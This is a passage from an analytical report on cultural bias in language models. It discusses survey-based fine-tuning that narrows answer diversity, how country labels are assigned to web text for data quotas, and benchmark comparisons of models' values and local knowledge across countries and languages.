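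The first of these results is encouraging for developers because it suggests that a modest dataset can correct a lean without new pretraining. But the leans in this experiment came from earlier fine-tuning on the same questions, and a lean built up over trillions of tokens of web text may be harder to remove. Developers also have to set quotas that determine whose answers go into the balanced dataset and in what shares. Because fine-tuning tends to exaggerate imbalances, a mistake in those quotas could matter more than the same mistake in pretraining.

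### Closer to the average, with less variety

Survey answers seem well suited to setting norms after pretraining because a survey already has a sampling frame, so several teams have fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey. The fine-tuned models usually matched people's answers better on average but lost much of the variety in those answers.

Some of that variety disappears before anyone trains on a survey. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model through Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. At each stage, the model read short descriptions of real survey respondents from twelve countries and guessed their answers. Ziaei then calculated, for each question in each country,

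spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The ratio averaged 1.22 for the pretrained model, fell to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, and was 0.60 after the last stage. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct guesses only from 50.3% to 51.2%.

Training on the survey itself raised accuracy to 57.9%, the best result of any model in the study, but lowered the spread ratio to 0.50. The model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in Western, rich and democratic countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Sampling the model's answers more randomly hardly changed the spread.

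Rewarding a model for accuracy can reduce the variety of its answers. Suppose 60% of a country's people think grown children should live with their parents, and a model can't tell from a description which people agree. If it always answers yes, it is right 60% of the time. If it answers yes for a random 60% of people, it is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training that rewards correct guesses therefore favours giving everyone the majority's answer, which leaves out the view of the other 40%.

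Fine-tuning on survey answers that differ between countries can also leave a model giving much the same answers for every country. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on survey answers from 14 countries, then compared the answers each model gave when playing people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 on their measure of difference between countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, although all six had moved closer to people's answers on average. Leaving out the American and Australian training data didn't prevent the drop.

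Correcting a model's error for one group can also shift the error to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Polish model on the five demographic groups whose survey answers it matched worst. This took less than 15 minutes on one processor and cut the mismatch by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

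Some of the apparent gains have little to do with culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that survey training improved a pretrained Llama model's results on other cultural tests but worsened those of the instruction-tuned version. The pretrained model improved partly because it gave fewer invalid answers. There is also no standard method for choosing better data. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (Masoud, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning datasets in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese and found that the properties associated with better cultural scores differed by language and model.

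These losses matter little for norms that a whole country shares, such as its emergency number. But on family life, religion or politics, fine-tuning on survey answers tends to replace a society's disagreement with its majority view.

### Naming the country in the prompt

The easiest way to choose a norm is to name the country in the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues found that this recovered a good deal of local knowledge. It works less well for values, and the prompt's wording makes a large difference.

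Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four large models for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the answers of people in that country. When the models answered in English with no country named, the distance averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced the distance. A negative number means the distance increased.

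| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the local language, with no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Say that the user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Ask the model to answer as a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Ask the model to predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

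Even the best prompts closed only about a fifth of the distance. No prompt could have closed all of it, because a model gave one answer to each question while people in any country gave several. The prompts helped most with religion, gender roles and work, but questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

The second row is closest to ordinary use, such as when someone in Amman mentions where they live and asks for advice. GPT-5.4 changed its answers, but the new ones were barely closer to those of people in the user's country. The last row shows that it predicted the country's opinions considerably better when asked to. The model had learned something about those opinions but made little use of it when the prompt only mentioned where the user was from. That isn't necessarily a fault. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether a model should adjust its answers to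 a user's country at all, and a Jordanian who asks whether to move in with her parents may not want to hear what most Jordanians think.

Prompts that name a culture also reduce the variety of models' answers. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture brought models' answers closer to the participants', but the models' answers varied less than people's did and resembled those of some subgroups more than others.

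Yao and colleagues also question the usual data for preference optimisation. A person may choose one response over another for its values, or only because it is clearer or better written, and two people can give the same advice for different reasons. They therefore asked participants to state which values should take priority in specific situations, such as family disputes. They recruited at least 150 people per community and sought a range of ages, sexes and regions or ethnic groups, without trying to match the exact population shares. Biber similarly recommended putting range before proportion when sampling texts. A team that sets norms after pretraining can thus keep the web text unchanged, but it still has to sample people.

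### How much culture the later stages contain

Setting norms late also assumes that the later training data covers them. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, argue that it mostly doesn't. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from public training datasets by subject, task, place, language and type of cultural content. The model tagged 65% of the sampled pretraining documents as cultural, compared with 12% of the prompts in a large instruction dataset and less than 1% of those in a dataset for training models to reason. The later datasets concentrate on mathematics, science and technology, which rarely involve local customs.

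The decline isn't quite steady, since 18% of the prompts in a preference dataset were cultural. It isn't inevitable either, because the share was 68% in the Aya dataset, which volunteers wrote in many languages.

The 65% figure needs more caution than the others. Sahu and colleagues sampled the pretraining documents from CulturaX, a web corpus of 7.18 billion documents. They drew 100,000 in English and up to 10,000 in each other language, about 860,000 in total. English made up only about 12% of the sample, and a small language counted as much as German or Spanish. The 65% is therefore closer to an average across languages than to the share of cultural documents in the whole corpus.

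If, for example, 50% of English documents and 67% of all others were cultural, the sample would give the reported 65%. But if English made up half of the real corpus, the true share would be 58.5%. Sahu and colleagues could correct for this by weighting each language by its size. Their tagger also read whole documents from the web but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line request is. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. The gap between 65% and 12% is wide enough that some decline would probably remain after correcting for these problems, but its size is uncertain.

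A low share in the later stages doesn't prove that a model forgets what it learned earlier, and Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much it forgets. They tested two remedies on small multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters. In the first, they further trained an already fine-tuned model on the cultural 15% of a translated instruction dataset. In the second, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole dataset, with and without tags attached to the prompts and responses. They left out many of the tags at random so that the model would learn to work without them.

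Sahu and colleagues' headline results favour the tags. The cultural subset raised the NormAd score by only 0.2 points, and lowered BLEnD by 0.8 and a mathematics test score by 5. The tags raised NormAd by 8 points, lowered BLEnD by 1 and did not change the mathematics score. But they ran NormAd in four ways, and these NormAd figures come from one of them.

| How they ran NormAd | Change from training on the cultural subset | Change from adding tags |
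|---|---|---|
| Several languages, direct answers | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Several languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, direct answers | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

The cultural subset helped a little in all four, whereas the tags helped only when the model answered directly and hurt when it reasoned first. Perhaps a model that has learned to produce tags does a little reasoning about place and subject before it answers, which would help most when it has no other chance to reason. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The tags also covered subject, task and language as well as culture and place, so even the 8-point gain can't be credited to the cultural labels alone.

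## Whether web text can be sorted by culture

Quotas and source labels both depend on sorting web pages into strata. So far, this works passably for countries on part of the web and poorly for cultures. Someone sorting pages usually has only the text and the URL, whereas a survey interviewer can ask people where they live.

### Countries by web address

The simplest method assigns each web page to a country by the ending of its address, as Dunn and Adams did for their web corpus. They found a correlation of 0.39 between a country's population and its number of words in the corpus, which rose to 0.49 after they adjusted for internet access. Squaring these correlations shows that population accounts for about 15% of the variation in word counts between countries, or about 24% with the adjustment. Some of the remaining variation reflects how much people write for the web, and some reflects text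 the method misses.

The method misses most American text because Dunn and Adams left out .com. In a crawl from early 2025, Common Crawl counted 43.5% of addresses under .com and 0.18% under .us, half as many as under Slovakia's .sk. Anyone in the world can use .com, but *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) notes that it is especially popular in the United States in place of .us. Estonians, by contrast, use .ee extensively, and Estonia's share of the words in Dunn and Adams's data was 2.9 percentage points above its share of the world's population.

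A developer who set quotas from these counts would worsen the imbalance by giving American norms more influence, because the counts miss most American pages. North America has 4.8% of the people and 1.4% of the counted words, so matching the population would require giving text labelled as North American 3.4 times its natural weight. The .com pages would presumably stay in the training data as well, since few developers would discard two fifths of the web.

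A larger word count doesn't settle the matter. *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) describes the Corpus of Global Language Use, which grew from 16.65 billion words to 423 billion. The new version drew on nearly twice as many web pages, raised the limit on pages per country and recognised country domains in non-Latin scripts, but still left out .com. The table shows how the regional shares changed and the weights each version would need to match the population.

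| Region | Share of people | Share of words, first version | Share of words, larger version | Implied weight, first version | Implied weight, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 12.2% | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 33.7% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 15.3% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 3.9 | 7.3 |

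A developer correcting the first version would more than triple its North American text, while one correcting the larger version would cut it by 60%. Words per country in the two versions correlated at only 0.29, although both came from Common Crawl and used the same rule for assigning countries. South Asia is far too small in both versions, so a developer could be fairly confident that it needs more text, but less sure how much more.

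Dunn suggests sampling the larger corpus down to match population, since it is big enough to allow this. The correlation between the amount of text from a country and its population was 0.43, and it rose to 0.57 when Dunn adjusted population for both internet access and income per person. These adjustments help predict how much text a country will produce, but they are a poor basis for quotas, because a country where half the people are offline would get half the text its population warrants.

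The crawl also changes from year to year. Common Crawl's *by year and continent* puts European country domains at 22.8% of pages in 2012, 6.0% in 2013 and 29.7% in 2026. The web can't have changed that much between 2012 and 2013, so most of that drop must come from how Common Crawl chose pages. African country domains have never exceeded 0.63% of pages.

Slovakia's registry publishes a list of all 493,505 registered .sk domains, which gives researchers a rare chance to check a crawl against a proper sampling frame. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how many sites refuse AI training, used a random sample of 10,000 domains from that list. Only 2,254 appeared in three months of Common Crawl data, so the researchers crawled the other 7,746 to see how the missing sites differed. Germany's registry doesn't publish its list, and the crawl data covered just 13.4% of registered .de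 domains.

Even sorting web text by the country ending of its address can misclassify it. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists endings that website owners choose for their sound, such as Tuvalu's .tv and Niue's .nu. According to *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), France's .fr is commonly used in 14 countries and territories, most of them African, and is more popular than the local ending in places such as Senegal and Mali. If a newspaper in Dakar uses .fr, sorting by ending counts its articles as French.

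### Sorting 30.9 billion documents

The most ambitious attempt to sort pretraining data by place and culture is *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), which uses the whole web address instead of only its ending. It labels all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English predecessor, FineWeb.

The first step was to build a lookup table from Common Crawl records dating from 2008 to 2026. Each record counted as a weighted vote linking a website, or a section of one, to a country. A vote carried the most weight when the address's country ending, the language setting in the page's code and the language setting sent by its server all agreed. A hint such as "/uk/" in the address counted for half as much when nothing else supported it. A website's label was rated high-confidence if the site had at least 20 weighted votes from at least three crawls, with at least 90% of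 them for one country.

The researchers then sorted every document by looking up its web address in the table, without consulting the text. If the table had no entry, they tried other hints in the address and finally the country ending, ignoring endings such as .tv and .io that sites from other countries often use.

This gave a region to 25.6% of the documents, and a high-confidence region to 7.7%. English was the main difficulty. An earlier version of the dataset, which had all the multilingual pages but only a small sample of the English ones, had regions for 55% of its documents. Of the 25.4 billion English pages the researchers added later, only about 19% received a region. Labels are therefore scarcest in English, the language whose norms developers would most want to keep in proportion.

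The labels that do exist for English also seem skewed. The largest group in the dataset is English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, ahead of English from the United States. Yet when Lucy and colleagues used website owners' descriptions of themselves to work out where English-language sites were based, they found 3 million in the United States and about 800,000 in the United Kingdom. They counted websites rather than documents, but British sites would need to average nearly four times as many pages as American ones for the United Kingdom to come out ahead. A likelier explanation is that many American pages are on .com sites and have no label.

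A quota is less effective when many pages have no label. Suppose a developer raises Kenyan pages to 10% of the labelled quarter of the data, while they make up 1% of the rest. Kenyan pages are then about 3.3% of the whole. To reach 10%, the developer would have to discard most of the unlabelled pages or raise the Kenyan share of the labelled ones much further. The developer wouldn't know how much further, because the Kenyan share of the unlabelled pages is unknown in practice.

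Al Ghussin and colleagues had no correct answers to grade the labels against, so they compared them with two other signals, the country of the server that delivers the page and the locale that the page declares. They took 1,000 addresses at each level of confidence and compared those for which the signals were available.

| Confidence in the region label | Share of all documents | Same country as the server | Same country as the declared locale | All three differ |
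|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.7% | 21.9% | 41.4% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 3.6% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Low | 3.7% | 17.1% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Address hint or country ending only | 10.6% | 37.8% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

A label that disagrees with the server's location may still be correct, because an Egyptian recipe site may rent space on a machine in France. The site's declared locale is a better check, although owners may never have changed the default setting. Labels match the declared locale much less often as their confidence falls, so the confidence levels are informative. But even high-confidence labels match it less than half the time, and nobody knows how many of the mismatches are labeling errors. Al Ghussin and colleagues recommend the labels only as weak evidence for auditing a corpus.

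### From topics to cultural categories

Region labels suggest where a document comes from, but a quota for norms about family life also requires knowing what the document is about. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore took up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 locales and used software to group them into topics, about 135 per locale. They sorted the topics into 14 categories from an existing taxonomy of culture, including knowledge, norms and morals, dialects and relationships. They used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to choose a category for each topic, and a language model reviewed nearly all the choices and changed 7% of them.

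Two people then independently sorted 100 of the topics. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators' agreement was κ = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If they would have agreed on 10% of topics by chance, they actually agreed on about a third. After discussion they settled on a category for 85 topics, and the software's final choice matched theirs on 22% of those.

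People can disagree because a page may fit several categories. The software filed American restaurant dining under "concepts", Egyptian sports media under "context" and Korean education under "demographics". A page about a wedding could reasonably go under norms, relationships or artifacts. The annotators who checked cultural tags for Sahu and colleagues also had trouble agreeing on what counts as cultural at all. A developer can't fill a quota for "norms and morals" if two careful readers would choose different pages for it.

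The broad counts are more robust than the individual labels. Al Ghussin and colleagues divided the world into 19 regions and found at least 50 documents for each of the 266 combinations of region and category. When they scrambled the category labels 1,000 times at the observed error rate, every combination still had at least 50. However, 50 documents is very few in a collection of 30.9 billion, and some regions had more than a hundred times as much text as others.

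They also did not change the region labels in this test, and errors in those labels could matter more. In an earlier version with less English, the Caribbean appeared to have gaps in every category. Adding the rest of the English pages filled them, bringing the region's English documents to 66.5 million, compared with 3.6 million in its other main languages. Some of that English surely comes from places such as Jamaica, but some of the added pages may have little to do with the Caribbean, because outsiders use the domains of several small islands. Dunn and Adams excluded Anguilla's .ai and Antigua's .ag for this reason.

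Many of the smaller strata depend on very few sources. In 34% of locales, more than half the documents came from one website. In 83 locales, all of them came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a site that publishes machine translations. A quota for such a locale would mostly increase the influence of one publisher.

### Egypt and Morocco, India and the United States

Even with these errors, the dataset contains good evidence against using language as the only stratum. Al Ghussin and colleagues calculated how each locale's text divides among the 14 categories, then compared the distributions of countries that share a language. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

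Arabic texts from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, and English texts from India and the United States were 0.071 apart. Chinese texts from China and Taiwan differed by 0.047, the Spanish pair by 0.035, and the Portuguese pair by 0.028. To see how much of this could be chance, the researchers split documents from the same locale into random halves. The halves were less than 0.002 apart in 95% of cases, so the Egyptian and Moroccan texts differ by about forty times as much as chance would usually produce.

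These distances are still modest. With only two categories, 0.079 would mean that one category made up about 50% of the text in one country and 59% in the other. The true difference could be larger, because the software spread each topic thinly across all 14 categories, which makes countries look more alike. It could also be smaller if one large site supplies much of the Moroccan text. Both random halves would then contain that site, so the test couldn't distinguish a difference between countries from a difference between publishers.

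Studies of wording and grammar also suggest that web text differs by country, without relying on cultural categories. Dunn compared how common each word is in different countries' web text in the same language. The average correlation between countries was 0.76 for English and 0.63 for Arabic, so combining Arabic pages from different countries mixes more varied text than combining English ones. In *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (Dunn, 2021), models learned to predict a text sample's country from grammar alone, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Russian, which would not have been possible if country domains were meaningless as labels.

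Country labels also give fairly consistent results across different kinds of text. *Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures* (Dunn, 2021) compares web pages with tweets for 84 national varieties of nine languages. If labels such as "Mexican Spanish" identify real varieties, the gap between web pages and tweets should be about the same size for each variety, and on the whole it was. Dunn distinguishes this reliability from validity. If farmers in Chiapas post neither web pages nor tweets, the two sources can agree and still misrepresent Mexico.

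### What an address reveals about a writer

A web page's country domain does not identify its author. A bride in Fez, a hotel that hosts weddings for foreigners, or a Paris agency hired by the hotel could have written a page about a traditional wedding on .ma, Morocco's domain. Only the bride's account is good evidence of what Moroccans expect of a wedding guest. Dunn concedes that the author of a web page may be unknowable, and claims only that someone in the country produced the text. The compilers of the British National Corpus could consult dust jackets, but they still did not know where the author lived for 65% of the written words.

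*AtlasNLP* (2026) catalogues datasets and records the country each one represents separately from the country where its creators work. It does not count language alone as explicit evidence of the country represented. A sampling frame would also need to record both countries, because a British travel guide to Egypt describes Egyptian customs from a British point of view.

A website's description of itself is better evidence of its country than its web address. Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to 63% of their websites using place names on "about" pages, compared with 10% using country domains. When they checked 200 pages by hand, 79.5% of the sites with a country came from, or were based in, the one their page mentioned most. The method works only for sites that have an "about" page, and some of its errors are predictable, as when a company lists the countries it ships to.

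Knowing a website's country doesn't show who is writing or for whom. About three quarters of the websites belonged to organisations. Travel was the most common subject among sites linked to Northern Africa, at 9%, and Lucy and colleagues warn that such sites may be written for outsiders and not reflect how local people communicate. *MAPLE* found that a web address can be enough for predicting news text, because it identifies the outlet. But knowing that a site belongs to a business in Tunisia reveals little about how families there divide an inheritance.

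Some people leave no public text to sort. Though Chichewa is the most widely spoken language in Malawi, the high-quality sample for Chichewa from that country drew on a locale with only 546 documents. People who can't read, have no internet connection, or use the internet only for private messages may not appear even there. Most people also don't write down what everyone around them already knows, such as when to take off their shoes. Better labels can show that a stratum is nearly empty, but a developer would have to record or commission material to fill it.

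### How accurate the labels would need to be

How accurately a frame must label pages depends on how much error its quotas can tolerate. Dividing the Spanish text among the six countries by population gives Mexico a quota of 39%. If 95% of the pages labelled Mexican are Mexican, Mexico's actual share is 37%, which is probably close enough. If only 70% are, its share is 27%, not counting any Mexican pages labelled as another country's. A precision of about 95% is therefore a sensible target for a large country.

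The same target is much harder to reach for a small one. Let *p* be a country's true share of the pages, *r* the fraction of its pages that get the right label, and *e* the fraction of everyone else's pages that get its label by mistake. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *e*(1 − *p*))

Suppose one page in a thousand is Moroccan and 80% of those are labelled correctly. If 0.5% of foreign pages get the Moroccan label, only 14% of the stratum will be Moroccan. Reaching 95% would require mislabelling no more than one foreign page in about 24,000. A developer could get closer by accepting only high-confidence labels, which loses some Moroccan pages but removes many more foreign ones.

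Losing pages does little harm if the loss is even across different kinds of writers. Suppose half of a country's pages are personal and half are commercial, and the labels identify 60% of the commercial pages but only 20% of the personal ones. The labelled stratum is then only a quarter personal, even if every label in it is correct. Meng's correlation between being in the sample and holding a view then occurs within the stratum too. A frame would need roughly equal detection rates for different kinds of writers, and a test of overall accuracy can't establish that it has them.

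Developers could check most of this by hand at modest cost. Residents of each country could search a random sample of its labelled pages for an owner, an address or a local phone number. Checking about 460 pages would be enough to measure a precision near 95% to within two points. A random sample of 1,000 unlabelled .com pages would show what share is American to within about three points, if the reviewers could place nearly all of them. That would be enough to correct the North American total. Where a registry publishes its list of domains, as Slovakia's does, developers could also sample from it to find out what the crawl missed.

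These checks don't show whether the pages reflect the country's norms. To test that, developers could take a survey question that residents have answered, such as whether grown children should live with their parents, and have local readers judge which answer each page in a random sample of relevant pages implies. If 60% of residents say yes but only 30% of the pages imply yes, the stratum comes from the right country, but its writers don't represent the residents on this question. The readers would also need much higher agreement than a κ of 0.25, which should be easier to reach on one concrete question than on 14 abstract categories.

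## How far multilingual models lean toward particular cultures

Researchers can use survey questions to test models as well as sets of web pages. They can ask a model a question already put to residents of many countries, such as whether grown children should live with their parents, and see whose answers are closest to the model's. Most of the evidence that models lean toward particular societies comes from comparisons like this. Developers considering quotas need a reliable measure of a model's lean to tell whether a new data mixture has corrected it.

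### Turning survey answers into a distance

Researchers take most of their questions from the World Values Survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that its latest wave covered 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. The table shows invented answers from two countries and a model to a hypothetical question about whether grown children should live with their parents until they marry.

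| Answer | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Agree | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Disagree | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Disagree strongly | 10% | 40% | 20% |

To compare two columns, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, count how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one column into the other. Turning the model's column into country B's means moving 10% of the answers from "agree" to "disagree" and 20% from "disagree" to "disagree strongly", an average of 0.3 steps per answer. Turning it into country A's takes 0.7 steps. Then

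score = 1 − average steps / (number of options − 1)

The model scores 0.90 with country B and 0.77 with country A, so it leans toward B on this question. The two countries score 0.67 with each other. A researcher averages the scores over all the questions and repeats the comparison for every country.

A researcher can get the model's percentages by reading the probability of each option directly, by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to state percentages, as Liu and colleagues did. The results can differ, because a model that reports a split in opinion may still give the majority's answer every time.

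Two early studies introduced the methods that most later ones use. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues compared the probabilities that a Claude model gave to each answer in international opinion polls with the poll results, which they published as GlobalOpinionQA. According to Liu and colleagues, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map condenses ten survey questions into two scores per country, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeats the test on other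 models.

### Whose values the answers resemble

Liu and colleagues put 144 questions to eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared their answers with answers from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States, 0.895 with Chile, 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Its answers weren't especially close to China's, and its pattern of scores across countries resembled GPT-4's.

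A raw ranking can mislead, as the score for Chile shows. In some countries, opinions are near the world average, so any middling set of answers will score well there. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the average of all countries' answers against each country. That average was closer to Chile than DeepSeek-R1 was, so the model's high score there doesn't indicate a lean toward Chile. The model was about as close to the United States as the world average was. It was closer than the average to some other rich countries, but further than the average from most of the rest, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya.

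A second comparison from late 2025 found a stronger American lean but used a weaker measure. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. With no country named, five of the eight scored closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest, differing by a total of 52 points across the six dimensions, while GPT-5 differed by 87. The two DeepSeek models differed from China by an average of more than 40 points per dimension.

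However, Luther and Brown compared the models with only six countries, so "closest to the United States" means closer than to China, France, India, Iran or Japan. Hofstede's formulas also include a constant for each dimension, which Luther and Brown set so that the midpoint of the scale was 50. A different constant would shift every model along that dimension and could change which country is nearest. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were nearest to Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT models on the cultural map.

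In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether this lean fades as models get better at other languages, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on topics such as religion, work and the environment, and counted how many of the imagined people were in favour. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to where these people lived. The researchers then checked whether the topics the imagined people favoured were also popular with real people.

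Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, models that did better on language tests also matched the speakers' opinions better in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, this held clearly only in English, and in Dutch the estimated relationship was negative. Three models per family are too few to establish a trend, but they show that better Dutch doesn't guarantee a closer match with Dutch opinion. When working in Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than Dutch people. Three matched Americans better than Danes in Danish, and none matched Americans better than Portuguese and Brazilian people in Portuguese.

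None of the models matched any population's opinions well. The best correlations with real opinion were around 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. American opinion would usually predict Danish opinion better than these models did. Much of the problem was noise, since the models' answers varied more between repetitions than the survey results did when Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the respondents. A model's consistency predicted its match with people better than its language ability did.

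Developers in several countries have built regional models to correct this lean. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones. When the questions were in English and named no country, all six Indian models were farther from India on the cultural map than the United States was. The researchers also chose 94 poll questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. Three of the Indian models leaned toward the American answers, and the other three fell near the middle. Sarvam-M, which came closest to India on the map, leaned toward American opinion by 22% of the maximum possible, more than the French model its developers started from.

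One of the questions is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Its answer is closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion, but far more one-sided than American opinion. A low score isn't necessarily a defect. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that closeness to survey answers doesn't make a model morally or politically correct. Many Indian developers would presumably not want their model to recommend military rule.

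### Knowledge of local facts and customs

Values and knowledge need separate tests, because a model can correctly describe how Indians greet their elders without expressing Indian views on authority. Agarwal and colleagues also asked their twelve models multiple-choice questions about customs, 46 on India and 20 on the United States. All twelve did better on the American questions, by 16 percentage points on average. But the two sets contain different questions, and the Indian ones may be harder. The researchers asked each question 120 times to even out the effects of answer order and chance, but their sample of American customs is still only 20 questions.

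Comparing each Indian model with the general model its developers started from avoids this problem, because both answered the same questions. Of the four Indian models, one scored 3 points higher than its parent on Indian customs, and three scored 2 to 12 points lower. On the Indian questions in an etiquette test, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with the left hand, Sarvam-M scored 35% and its parent 61%. There were only 29 of these questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results don't suggest that regional training added much knowledge of India.

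These models were fairly small, and most of the questions were in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find out whether models reach local knowledge better through the local language. Raw scores aren't enough to tell, because a model may know more about Nepal in Nepali but understand Nepali so poorly that it still scores higher in English.

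Zhang and colleagues therefore asked two kinds of question in both languages. General questions, on subjects such as science, require no local knowledge, so the difference between a model's Nepali and English results reflects its command of Nepali. Local questions, mostly from regional exams, depend on both language and knowledge. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves the part due to knowledge:

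knowledge advantage = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

Each term is in log-odds and comes from a statistical model that adjusts for how hard each question is. The table groups the 13 languages by how much digital text and other material each has, from least to most. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Languages | Local language minus English, general questions | Local language minus English, local questions | Knowledge advantage |
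|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model gets 70% of questions right in English, the first row implies that switching to Telugu or Nepali would lower its score to about 41% on general questions of the same difficulty, but only to about 64% on local ones. The model would still do worse on local questions in the local language than in English, but by much less than its weak command of the language would predict. The knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The strongest commercial models, which have a better command of other languages, usually answered local questions better in the local language than in English.

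This seems to conflict with Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that models do better on local questions in English. But their English questions named the country and their local-language ones didn't, whereas Zhang and colleagues named it in both. Agarwal and colleagues' results also fit. Translating their questions into Hindi lowered scores on both Indian and American customs, though it narrowed the gap between them by about 2 points.

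Translation may account for part of the advantage. The general questions were translated from English, while the local ones came from local sources and Claude translated them into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on general questions and English scores on local ones, and both effects increase the calculated advantage. Native speakers checked the local questions and kept only good translations, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. An advantage of 0.7 or more is probably too large to come from translation error alone, though its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

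A model's origin also affects its knowledge and its values differently. Qwen and GLM models, which were developed in China, had a knowledge advantage in Chinese that was 0.70 larger than that of other models. Results were similar for models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic and models from France in French. Yet Nguyen and Ahmad found three Qwen models in the self-expression half of the cultural map, along with the Western models, at least when they asked in English. A developer can apparently teach a model a good deal about a country without bringing the model's stated values much closer to those of its people.

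### Asking in another language

Prompting a model in a country's language can move its stated values closer to that country's, but the language can matter much less when the prompt names the country. Liu and colleagues translated their questions for ten countries and found that the local language brought answers closer in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The average score for closeness to China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and the score for Germany rose from 0.841 in English to 0.861 in German. When GPT-5 was told to answer as a Chinese person, it scored 0.895 in English and 0.898 in Chinese.

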